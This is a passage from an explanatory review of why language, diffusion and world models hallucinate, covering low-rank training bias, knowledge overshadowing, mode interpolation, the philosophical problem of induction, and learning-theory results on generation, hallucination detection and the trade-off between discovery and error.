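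Huang and colleagues trained both versions on a symbolic form of the task. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices inferred the missing implications. The researchers prove that the version with one matrix gives every possible implication the same probability if it starts from a symmetric point, however long it trains.

The difference comes from which solution training prefers when many would fit. Once the model fits its training statements, further training mostly makes it more confident in them, and its parameters drift towards the solution that reaches a given level of confidence with the smallest numbers. With a single matrix W, "smallest" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two matrices A and B, training keeps the entries of both small, and this amounts to minimising a different quantity for their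 product, the nuclear norm:

‖W‖\* = min ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), over all A and B with AB = W

The nuclear norm is also the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in the table. If every row is a multiple of one pattern, only one singular value is above zero. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore tends to favour tables with few patterns.

A table with three people and two columns is enough to show the effect. A 1 in the first column means that the person lives in Paris, and a 1 in the second means that the person speaks French. The first two people have both properties, and the data don't give the third person's language:

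| Person | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For x up to 1, the nuclear norm of this table is √(5 + x² + 2√2(1 − x)). It falls from 2.80 at x = 0 to its lowest value, 2.45, at x = 1, where all three rows are the same. The Frobenius norm is √(5 + x²), which is lowest at x = 0. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore sets the cell to 1, which predicts that Raul speaks French, while minimising the Frobenius norm leaves it at zero.

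If we change the heading of the second column to "codes in Java", the numbers stay the same, so the lowest nuclear norm is still at x = 1 and the table now implies that Raul codes in Java. The first inference is reasonable because French is the main language of Paris, but the second isn't, because cities don't have programming languages of their own, and neither fact is in the table.

The same calculation shows how few examples a rule needs. If k people have both entries and m people lack the second, the nuclear norm is lowest at x = √(k/m), or at 1 if k is larger than m. With four complete rows and 16 incomplete ones, as in each group of the fine-tuning experiment, x is 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove a matching result for their one-layer model. If the margin on the training statements is at least 1, the linked answer beats every other answer by at least √(k/m), capped at 1. This lower bound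 is above zero even when k is 1, so a single coincidence is enough to start a rule.

The proof assumes a fixed attention pattern and covers only one layer. Large language models have dozens of layers, so the theorem offers a plausible reason for their behaviour but doesn't establish that it is the actual reason.

### Confident completions of sentences

*'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* (Wong, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole sentences. All possible three-word sentences can be arranged in a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with one cell for each sentence. Training sets a target only for the word that follows each pair of words in the data, but the model gives a probability for every cell and so completes the table. Wong calls a sentence an artifact if it is absent from the training data but the model gives its last word a very high probability.

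Suppose the data contain "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese". A model might also complete "mouse eat" with "cheese", and a user who typed it would probably be satisfied. Suppose the data also list Jack and Jill as siblings, and Jane and John as siblings. The structure is the same, so the model might complete "Jack John" with "siblings", although the two may be father and son or strangers.

Jack and John either are siblings or they aren't, so Wong goes too far in concluding that whether an artifact is a generalisation or a hallucination is subjective. But Wong is right that the training sentences don't settle the question, and that the model would need data that contradict the artifact, such as a sentence calling Jack and John friends. Contrary data also weaken the inference about Raul. If a fourth person who lives in Paris and doesn't speak French is added to the table, the nuclear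 norm is lowest at about x = 0.43 instead of x = 1.

To see how common artifacts are, Wong trained a tiny attention model on 400 random sets of three-word sentences. Wong counted every unseen sentence whose last word the model gave a probability of at least 95%, and found 5 to 20 times as many of these artifacts as training sentences. A second experiment used 165 models and one set of 29 sentences. Smaller models produced more artifacts, perhaps because they have less room to store each sentence separately, but even the larger ones produced over ten times as many artifacts as training sentences.

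These counts are probably a poor guide to a chatbot's error rate, because they include every possible pair of words, most of which no user would ever type, and because, as Wong notes, nobody can make the same count for a large model. But they do show that a model can be very confident about cases it was never trained on.

### Common facts that displace rarer ones

Wong's artifacts fill cells that the data leave empty, but a frequent pattern can also displace a fact that the data contain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In their example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un, because the words "North Korea" appear with his name so often that they outweighed the word "singer".

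They measured it by training models from scratch on artificial statements, all of which counted as true. Some statements shared most of their words and differed in one part, which determined the answer. One answer was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the wording that called for the rarer answer and recorded how often they gave the common one, relative to how often they gave it correctly. This relative hallucination rate R rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

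R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. R also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the part that mattered. The lines fitted to these models predicted the rates of other models, fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%. They can't hold for every ratio, though, because the rate has a natural ceiling when the model gives the common answer every time.

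GPT-4o's answer to a variant of the Schrödinger's cat puzzle changed with the length of the prompt. When a short prompt said that someone puts a dead cat in the box and asked for the chance of finding it alive, GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. When a longer description of the apparatus surrounded the words "a dead cat", it answered 50%, which is right for the usual version of the puzzle.

Because of overshadowing, counting singletons misses some errors that generalisation causes. A fact may appear many times and still be overshadowed by one that appears a hundred times as often. The correct answer may still be recoverable from the model. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's answer probabilities with and without the neglected words, and favoured the answers that those words made more likely. On one of their tests, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%.

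Wong found more artifacts in smaller models, whereas Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger ones. These results don't strictly conflict, because Wong counted confident answers about unseen cases, while Zhang and colleagues counted wrong answers about seen cases. But neither result supports the general claim that larger models hallucinate more or less than smaller ones.

### Images that fall between the examples

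Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps, show a geometric version of the same process. At each step, the model uses an estimate of the score function, which points in the direction in which probability rises fastest. For a distribution q over a single number x, it is

s(x) = d/dx log q(x)

Suppose the data form two narrow clusters, one around 1 and one around 2. When little noise remains, the true score points firmly towards 1 just below 1.5 and firmly towards 2 just above it, so it jumps at the midpoint. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the learned score changes gradually and is too weak near the middle. A sample that starts there may not reach either cluster by the last step.

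Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, and then used it to generate 100 million numbers. A small share fell between neighbouring clusters, where the training data had none. They call this mode interpolation. The share shrank when they used more training data or more denoising steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, fewer numbers fell in the wider gap.

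They then generated numbers with the true score instead of the learned one, and the interpolation disappeared. This is good evidence that the smooth approximation causes it. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds to this evidence by showing that training the learned score to be smoother put more of the output between the clusters.

With pictures, the link is less direct. When Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures of triangles and other shapes, about 5% of its output showed the same shape twice, which no training picture did. These outputs lay between groups of training pictures in the network's internal representation, but they weren't blends of the pixels in two training pictures. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some with extra or missing fingers, and Aithal and colleagues suggest the same cause.

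### The same smoothing allows new images

A diffusion model that perfectly learned the score for its training data could only copy that data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) points out that a model never has access to the true distribution, only to a finite set of examples, and that the score that best fits those examples leads every sample back to one of them. The model can therefore produce a new picture only if it fails to learn that score exactly.

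How much smoothing is useful depends on the shape of the data. In *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), the training points lie on a circle. With too little smoothing of the score, the model reproduces the training points. With too much, its outputs drift towards the centre of the circle, where no valid point lies. A moderate amount gives new points along the circle. The valid and invalid outputs both fall between training points, and an output is valid if it lies on the true shape. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used smoothing to prevent copying. Of 1,000 images generated by a standard model, 128 were close copies of a training image, compared with only 4 when the scores were smoothest.

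Kamb and Ganguli traced new pictures to a more specific failure in convolutional networks, which process each part of an image using the pixels around it. Such a network can't compare the whole picture with a whole training picture, so each small patch moves towards some patch in the training data, and different patches can come to resemble parts of different training pictures. The result is a mosaic whose parts fit together locally. If the training set consists of one black picture and one white one, a network that processes only three-by-three patches can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns.

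This theory predicts individual pictures. Given the same starting noise as a trained network, Kamb and Ganguli's formulas closely reproduced its output. The median r² (the share of the variation in pixel values that the theory explains) was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four sets of small images. The formulas also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps of generation, each part of the picture depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so a region can become a leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has.

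Kamb and Ganguli explain wrong limb counts differently from how Aithal and colleagues explain extra fingers. Kamb and Ganguli's evidence is stronger because their theory predicts particular errors, but the theory fits less well when a network includes attention, which connects distant parts of an image. For one such network, its median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the model only copies. Most current image generators use attention, so neither account fully explains their mistakes. In both accounts, though, the same departure from copying produces errors and valid new pictures.

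### Filtering out the images in between

Aithal and colleagues built a filter for hallucinations from their explanation. At every step, a diffusion model has a current prediction of the finished picture, x̂₀. For valid outputs this prediction settles down, but for outputs between clusters it keeps changing. The filter measures the variance of the prediction over T of the steps,

Hal(x) = (1/T) Σₜ (x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ − mean of x̂₀)²

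and discards outputs for which it is high. On three artificial datasets, it removed 95–96% of hallucinations and kept 95–98% of valid outputs. On about 130 generated hands that Aithal and colleagues labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the faulty ones and kept 81% of the rest.

The share of discarded pictures that are valid depends on how common hallucinations are. In the experiment with shapes, about 500 of every 10,000 pictures were hallucinations. The filter discards 95% of these, or 475, along with 5% of the 9,500 valid pictures, which is another 475. Half of the discarded pictures are therefore valid. This hardly matters for triangles, since the model can always generate more, but it could matter in a search for rare valid structures.

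Rathkopf's objection that such a filter would also discard discoveries is more serious. Every output between clusters in the artificial datasets was false, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how the filter would treat true outputs in those gaps. It would probably discard many of them, because the learned score is least reliable where there are no training examples, whether or not something real exists there.

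Discarding unusual outputs may still be the right choice in some settings. Rathkopf mentions generative models for medical imaging that added a fracture-like line to an image of an unbroken bone. A hospital might accept losing some unusual but accurate images to avoid errors like that, whereas a chemist looking for new compounds might not want to discard unusual results.

### Where the data are thin

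These accounts all suggest that errors should be most common where a model has the fewest examples. Hansen and Wang tested this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) using a world model, which predicts the next frames of a video from the previous frames and a player's or robot's actions. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, including arcade games and robot control. The simulators could supply the correct frames for comparison.

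Hansen and Wang found three kinds of hallucination. In the first, the model misread the starting picture. For example, given an unfamiliar maze, it put the player and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of another maze from its training data. In the second, it ignored the player's actions and continued with a typical video. In the third, its predictions drifted into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong. All three were most common in situations that the training data rarely covered. Three measures of the model's instability, computed without the correct frames, each had a correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of its predictions.

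Changing the balance of the training data also changed the errors. The 20 tasks with the most footage made up 26% of all frames. When Hansen and Wang continued training with equal weight on every task and no new footage, all three measures improved somewhat. This fits the work on overshadowing, in which common patterns crowd out rare ones.

They then used the model's predictions to plan actions in ten tasks it had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, random actions scored 0.118 and planning with the model scored 0.276. After further training that included 50 recordings of each new task, chosen for the instability of the model's predictions, the score was 0.325. Recordings from human players or expert programs raised it to 0.362. Coverage matters, but "preventable" in the title seems too strong for gains of this size.

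More coverage helps here because the same rules govern every frame of a game, so footage of one situation is evidence about similar ones. It helps much less with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Thin coverage makes an error more likely, but a prediction about a rarely seen situation can still be correct, as many of this model's presumably were.

### How much one mechanism explains

Huang and colleagues claim that generalisation and hallucination after fine-tuning both come from out-of-context reasoning. Their results partly support this, because the models extended both real and arbitrary links. But the models extended the real link better, which needs an explanation if the mechanism is the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already connected Paris with French. This is plausible, since *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models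 learn new facts more slowly than facts that agree with what they already know.

If so, the comparison is less informative than it looks. A model that already connects Paris with French could answer the question about Raul without learning anything from the four examples in his group. The experiment didn't test a link that was both true and new to the models, as a scientific discovery would be. Such a link would lack French's advantage, so models would probably extend it about as well as an arbitrary one.

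It is also debatable whether the false answers in the main experiment were hallucinations. Raul doesn't exist, so no fact about him makes "Raul codes in Java" false. If every Parisian in the data whose programming language is known codes in Java, Java is a sensible guess. Huang and colleagues call it a hallucination because living in a city doesn't cause people to use a programming language. But a link doesn't have to be causal to support good predictions. It only has to hold for the people or cases that the data leave out. A falling barometer, for example, predicts storms well without causing them.

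The behaviour may also be less stable than results from one set of models suggest. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Success at out-of-context reasoning varied from copy to copy, possibly because the internal representations it relies on can break and recover during training.

Some false outputs don't come from extending a pattern to a new case. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training data or miscount the letters in a word. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) cites studies that trace errors to failures in retrieving stored knowledge and to conflicts between that knowledge and a document in the prompt. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause, in which a model that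 often repeats a chain of reasoning steps learns a shortcut from the first step to the last, which can lead to an unsupported conclusion.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it had already learned. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small model on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 new ones. Its accuracy on other previously learned facts reached 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When they left out the new facts, this accuracy stayed at about 96%.

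The model forgot more when the new names resembled those it had already learned. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new entries had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This resembles overgeneralisation, because what the model learned about one city-like name spread to others. But the model had already learned where Milan is, so a gap in its data didn't cause the mistakes.

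Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented the damage by penalising changes to the answer probabilities the model gave before it learned the new facts. The loss of accuracy shrank from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. This kind of training can therefore reduce at least some hallucinations without making a model much worse at learning. But the new facts were isolated ones, such as state capitals, so it is unclear whether the penalty would also stop a model from inferring Raul's language from the four people in his group.

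## Whether training data alone can separate truth from error

In the table about Raul, the numbers were the same whether the second column stood for speaking French or coding in Java, so no one could tell from the table which inference was sound. More data would probably settle that case. Whether data alone can be enough in general is an old problem in philosophy, and computer scientists have proved theorems about several formal versions of it.

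### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem in 1739. If bread has always nourished someone, she expects the next piece to do the same. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument that no reasoning supports this inference. It assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the uniformity principle. Logic alone can't prove the principle, because one can imagine without contradiction that the next piece of bread is poisonous. Experience can't prove it either, because the fact that the principle has held so far is evidence about the future only for someone who already accepts it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit.

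Some philosophers reply that logic can at least show that the next piece of bread will probably nourish. But they must then explain where the probabilities come from. Das and Srivastava note the same difficulty for language models. Many different sources could have produced the same training documents, so the documents alone don't determine how much a model hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala had to assume a probability distribution over possible worlds to prove their bound.

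The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that "the future will resemble the past" doesn't even pick out a single prediction. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before some future date t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that emeralds first observed after t will be blue. Collecting more emeralds before t doesn't help, because each of them fits both rules.

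Grue is a contrived example, but rules that hold only until a certain date are common. From August 2021 until July 2024, every accurate document that named the latest Summer Olympics identified them as the Tokyo Games.

Goodman's answer was that people have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue". He called predicates like "green" entrenched and thought we should prefer them. This matches how people reason, and a model trained on human writing presumably picks up the same preference. But a record of past use is one more fact about the past, so Hume's argument applies to it too. "Swan" and "white" were entrenched when Europeans believed that all swans were white, and then they found black swans in Australia.

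Simplicity is another possible reason to prefer "green", since the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but which word is simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before t and green otherwise), "green" is the complicated word, because it means "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise". Neural networks also have simplicity preferences, such as the preference for tables with few patterns, which filled in French and Java alike. Simplicity and entrenchment can make a guess reasonable, but the swans show that a simple, entrenched rule can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *The Problem of Induction*, by a different author and since replaced by Henderson's, describes what distinguishes good inductions from bad ones as a question that "seems to have no rewarding general answer".

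### Identifying a language from examples

In 1967, Mark Gold modelled the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. A language here is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or, in recent work on hallucination, all true statements. The adversary secretly picks one language and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on. The learner gets no feedback on its guesses and never sees a string labelled as outside the language.

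*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example in which a learner sees strings from one of two sets, all strings or only those of even length, and must guess which. The learner should guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears and then switch. It will eventually settle on the correct set, but no fixed number of examples guarantees this, because after any number of even-length strings the next could have odd length.

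When the list of candidates is infinite, the learner can fail to ever settle on the right answer. In a simplified version of another of their examples, one candidate is the set of all integers, and the others are "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up", and so on. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and continues upwards. At some point the learner has to guess "0 and up", since the adversary could continue like this forever and that may be the right answer. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

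Gold proved that identification is impossible even for some simple families of languages. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families allow it, and few do. The difficulty comes from candidates that contain every true string and some false ones, because no true example ever conflicts with them. A candidate that lacks a true string is refuted when that string appears. Goodman's puzzle is easier in this respect because, if emeralds are in fact green, the first one observed after t refutes "grue".

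### Generating valid strings without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked the learner to produce strings that belong to the language and haven't appeared yet, rather than to name the language. From some point on, every string it produces must be valid. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection whose members fit in a numbered list, even an endless one.

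In the integer game, the learner can now produce 6, 7 and so on after seeing 5, because every candidate set that contains 5 also contains them. It doesn't need to know where the correct set starts. More generally, a new string is safe if it belongs to every candidate that fits the examples.

Sometimes no new string is safe in this sense. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each language is an evenly spaced sequence, such as 3, 7, 11 and so on, mixed with a finite number of arbitrary extra numbers. All the examples so far might be extras, so the learner can't be certain that any new number is valid. It can still take the two largest numbers it has seen and continue with the same gap, such as 15 after 7 and 11. This always works once the adversary has shown every extra and the two largest numbers so far are both from the sequence. The learner makes mistakes before then, and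 it can't tell when it has stopped making them.

The general algorithm goes through the numbered list and keeps a candidate if it contains all the examples and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. The candidates it keeps form a chain, each a subset of the one before. The true language eventually joins this chain permanently, because the examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. Every later language in the chain is then a subset of the true language. As it moves along the list, the algorithm always outputs a string from the last language in the chain that it has reached. Eventually all its outputs are valid, though it can't determine which language in the chain is the true one.

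This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's result that calibrated models must hallucinate, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm doesn't have to be calibrated and can therefore keep to a small part of the language. Their theorem also requires a countable list of possible languages, which excludes a world with infinitely many arbitrary facts. If there were infinitely many people with unrelated birthdays, for example, there would be too many possible worlds to list. A learner that guessed the birthdays of people it hadn't seen could be wrong every time, because the adversary could always choose a different date.

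Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study such uncountable collections. They prove that for some of them, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. They also consider algorithms that never stop making errors, but make them in only a limited share of their outputs. For every share above zero, they construct a collection for which that share is the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve. Even in this framework, whether a learner can stop hallucinating depends on how much structure the possible worlds have.

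### The trade-off between validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm first generates too broadly, producing false strings, and later narrows to an ever smaller part of the language. They asked whether every method has to give up breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that this is true for most collections. The paper defines a generator with breadth as one that can produce every valid string missing from its training data. If a collection isn't identifiable, such a generator must also be able to produce false strings. The proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, whether its examples are drawn randomly or chosen by an adversary.

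If a generator could produce every true string and no false ones, one could identify the true language by testing each candidate language against what the generator can produce. That is impossible for these collections of languages, so no generator can do this for them.

Suppose the lowest integer the learner has seen is −7. Any lower numbers it produces may be false, but if it never produces them, it may miss infinitely many true ones. Scientific predictions involve the same choice. A prediction that every remaining hypothesis implies is safe, but confirming it would rule none of them out, so a model that made only safe predictions could never help anyone choose between hypotheses.

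Kalavasis and colleagues also tried weaker definitions of breadth, including one that lets a generator miss any finite number of valid strings. Even that is impossible for these collections if the generator's range of outputs eventually stops changing. Panigrahi and colleagues report a more hopeful result by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei. For every countable collection, Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the true language. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can use up the other half as examples. The results are compatible because Kleinberg and Wei count everything the algorithm ever produces, while Kalavasis and colleagues count what a generator can produce at one time. A learner can therefore avoid errors and still say a great deal that is new, even where it can't have the whole true language available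 at once.

### Detecting hallucinations from true examples

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether a separate program could detect a model's hallucinations by adding a detector to Gold's game. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether a given model is able to produce any particular statement. From some point on, its verdict on whether everything the model can produce is true must always be correct. They prove that such a detector exists for a collection of languages exactly when a learner can identify the languages in it.

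In the straightforward half of the proof, a detector that can identify the true language goes through all possible statements and checks whether the model can produce one outside that language.

For the other half, suppose that a detector exists. A learner can use it to identify the language as follows:

1. Discard every candidate that lacks one of the examples. This eventually removes all the candidates that leave out something true.
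2. Treat each remaining candidate as if it were a model, and ask the detector whether that model hallucinates. The detector eventually flags every candidate that allows too much.
3. Guess the first candidate on the list that passes both checks. From some point on, this is the true language.

The game with integers shows why detection can fail. Suppose a model can produce any integer. While the adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, the detector must at some point declare that the model hallucinates, because the true statements may be only the integers from 0 up. The adversary then shows −1, and the detector must eventually declare the same thing again, because the true statements may now be only the integers from −1 up. If the adversary keeps doing this, every integer turns out to be true, and the detector has wrongly declared infinitely often that the model hallucinates.

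Karbasi and colleagues give another example, in which each language consists of the multiples of some number, and wrongly state that no detector exists for this family. The smallest multiple of a number is the number itself, which must eventually appear, so a learner that always guesses "the multiples of the smallest number so far" will eventually settle on the right language. Their theorem then implies that a detector exists too. The error in the example does not affect the theorem.

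### What labelled false examples add

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. Their detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and reports a hallucination if it can. Every statement eventually appears with its label, so the detector eventually finds any error.

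The detector recognises an error only after an expert has labelled that exact statement, so it could not be used to judge a novel prediction.

An older result of Gold's is that a learner given statements labelled true or false can identify any language on a countable list by guessing the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. A candidate that allows too much is eventually ruled out, when a statement it wrongly allows appears with the label "false". Once the learner has found the right language, it can also judge unlabelled statements. Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to show that labelled false examples let a learner combine validity with breadth.

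In the game with integers, a single example labelled false can be enough to identify the answer. If the learner has seen −7 and then learns that −8 is false, the answer must be "−7 and up", which no number of true examples could have established.

However, examples labelled as false help only where the remaining candidate generalisations disagree. Learning that no emerald observed before t was blue doesn't count against "grue", because "green" and "grue" both predict it. Such examples also don't help much with arbitrary facts. Telling a model that Adam Kalai wasn't born on 3 July leaves 364 other dates and gives no information about anyone else's birthday.

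Both papers present their results as support for training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. These ratings contain information about errors that ordinary text lacks. But the theorems assume that the labels are correct and eventually cover every statement. People can reliably label only what they can check, and checking an untested claim means testing it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some labels are wrong, and how many labels a detector needs.

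### How far the results reach

The impossibility results depend on candidate worlds that contain all the truths plus some errors. No such candidate exists if every question has exactly one right answer, as many real questions do. Any two candidate worlds must then disagree on the answer to some question, and the true answer, when it appears, rules out the wrong world. For example, a true statement of someone's birthday rules out 364 false ones. A learner that always guesses the first world on a countable list that fits the examples so far will therefore eventually be right, without any labelled errors. But it can't tell when it has succeeded, because those examples may also fit a wrong world that only a later example will rule out.

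The results apply much more directly to claims that something exists. A collection of real court cases, however large, can't rule out an invented one unless someone knows that the collection is complete. A complete register can replace labelled false examples, because any case missing from it doesn't exist.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection must be even harder in practice, because the detector in their model has unlimited computing power and is given no false examples. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes earlier work on identification that did allow false examples, even infinitely many, and limited only how common they were.

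But the theoretical model also makes the detector's task harder than most real ones. The detector has to judge everything a language model could produce, so a single false statement among infinitely many true ones counts as a failure. A user usually wants to know whether one answer is correct, and a detector that is right 95% of the time would be valuable. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that only decide whether hallucinations exceed some threshold.

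Their theorem can't explain why language models were worse than people at spotting errors in experiments, although they present it as an explanation. It applies to any detector, human or machine, that learns only from true examples, so the people in those experiments must have drawn on something else, such as experience of being wrong.

The theorems also set no limit on how long learning takes. This is less of a problem for valid generation. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with random examples, the chance that a suitable generator can still produce an invalid string falls exponentially with the number of examples. But the rate depends on the unknown source, so a developer can't calculate how many examples are enough.

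Most of these theorems concern models that choose what to say, but a model that answers users' questions has less choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe two languages made up of strings of the letters a and b. Both contain every string that begins with a. Of the strings that begin with b, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. If all the examples begin with a, a learner that chooses its own outputs can keep producing strings that begin with a and never be wrong. If a user asks it to complete a string that begins with b, it can only guess or abstain, because its examples fit both languages equally well, just as the emeralds observed so far fit both hypotheses in Goodman's puzzle.

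*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) argues that no signal inside a model can certify in every case that an answer is true. Under certain conditions, though, a program can instead check whether an answer goes beyond what a given body of outside evidence implies. Karpowicz adds that an answer can be correct without such support, or false despite it.

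## When unseen statements are likely enough to be worth testing

Evidence can make a statement more or less likely without proving or disproving it. Mendeleev couldn't deduce the density of eka-aluminium from the known elements, but they made a value near 6 much more likely than a value near 1 or 20. Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't account for such differences, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption and work out how many true new statements to expect from a model for each false one.

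### Observed, frontier and arbitrary statements

In this framework, a discovery is a valid novel prediction. If M(y) is the probability that a model generates statement y, the expected share of discoveries in its output is

Σ M(y) × P(y is true, given the data)

where y runs over the unseen statements. The model's probabilities add up to at most 1, so this sum can't be larger than the highest chance of truth that any unseen statement has. If they all have the same one-in-a-million chance, discoveries make up at most one in a million outputs, however the model was trained.

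Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide statements into three bands:

- The observed band contains the statements in the training data.
- The frontier contains unseen statements whose chance of being true, given the data, lies between α and β, where 0 < α ≤ β < 1.
- The arbitrary band contains the remaining unseen statements, which are all equally likely to be true and nearly all false.

In the chemistry of 1871, the atomic weight of aluminium was in the observed band, and Mendeleev's description of eka-aluminium was at the frontier. A guess at the birthday of the chemist who would later discover eka-aluminium would have been in the arbitrary band.

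A sum that nobody has written down is unseen but certain, so it doesn't clearly fit the definition. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat such statements as already known, because they follow from the data. This is awkward for mathematics, where every provable conjecture follows from the axioms and so counts as known, even if nobody has found a proof and mathematicians are unsure whether it is true. The three bands suit chemistry and biology better, because the existing data in those fields often don't determine the answer.

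### The discovery–hallucination exchange rate

Suppose that a share c of a model's output is on the frontier. Let g be the average chance that this output is true, counting each statement as often as the model produces it. The expected share of discoveries is then cg, and the expected share of frontier hallucinations is c(1 − g). Dividing the first by the second gives the exchange rate:

discoveries per frontier hallucination = g/(1 − g)

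If g is 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each frontier hallucination. If g is 0.01, it makes one for every 99. Each frontier statement has a chance between α and β, so g also lies between them, and the ratio of discoveries to frontier hallucinations can't exceed β/(1 − β). A model can improve this ratio by choosing the most likely candidates, but its predictions then become less surprising. Uzunoglu and colleagues associate incremental science with a frontier where β is near 1, and ambitious science, which produces many more errors, with one where α is near 0.

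The equation holds simply because every frontier statement is either true or false. The substantive claim, that β is below 1 and so even the best-supported new statements are sometimes wrong, is an assumption. If a field had many unseen statements with a 99% chance of being true, a model could make 99 discoveries there for every error.

The exchange rate also leaves out errors from the arbitrary band. Suppose 10% of a model's output is unseen, and 40% of that is arbitrary. Then 4% of all output is arbitrary, and almost all of it is false. The other 6% is on the frontier. If g is 0.2, discoveries make up 1.2% of all output and frontier hallucinations make up 4.8%, or four for each discovery. Including the arbitrary errors brings the total to about 8.8% of all output, or more than seven errors for each discovery.

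If the model produced twice as many new statements of the same kinds, its discoveries and errors would both double. If it abstained instead of producing arbitrary statements, it would keep all its discoveries and avoid almost half its errors. If it chose better among frontier candidates, so that g rose to 0.5, discoveries would rise to 3% and frontier hallucinations would fall to 3%.

### A ceiling and a floor on discovery

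Singletons don't show how large the frontier is, but they do show roughly how often a calibrated model will produce something new. Uzunoglu and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate, the number of singletons n₁ divided by the number of documents n, to limit the expected share of discoveries from both sides. With probability at least 1 − δ,

discoveries ≤ β × (n₁/n + Mis + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

discoveries ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (n₁/n − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n))

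Here Mis is the miscalibration, and s measures how rare truths are in the arbitrary band. The leakage, ρ, is the share of the model's unseen output that falls in the arbitrary band instead of on the frontier. Miscalibration raises the ceiling and lowers the floor, because a badly calibrated model may produce more or fewer new statements than its source would.

A perfectly calibrated model might have a singleton share of 10%, a leakage of 40%, and enough data to make the last terms negligible. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.4, discoveries make up between 0.6% and 4% of its output. A miscalibration of 0.05 would widen this range to between 0.3% and 6%.

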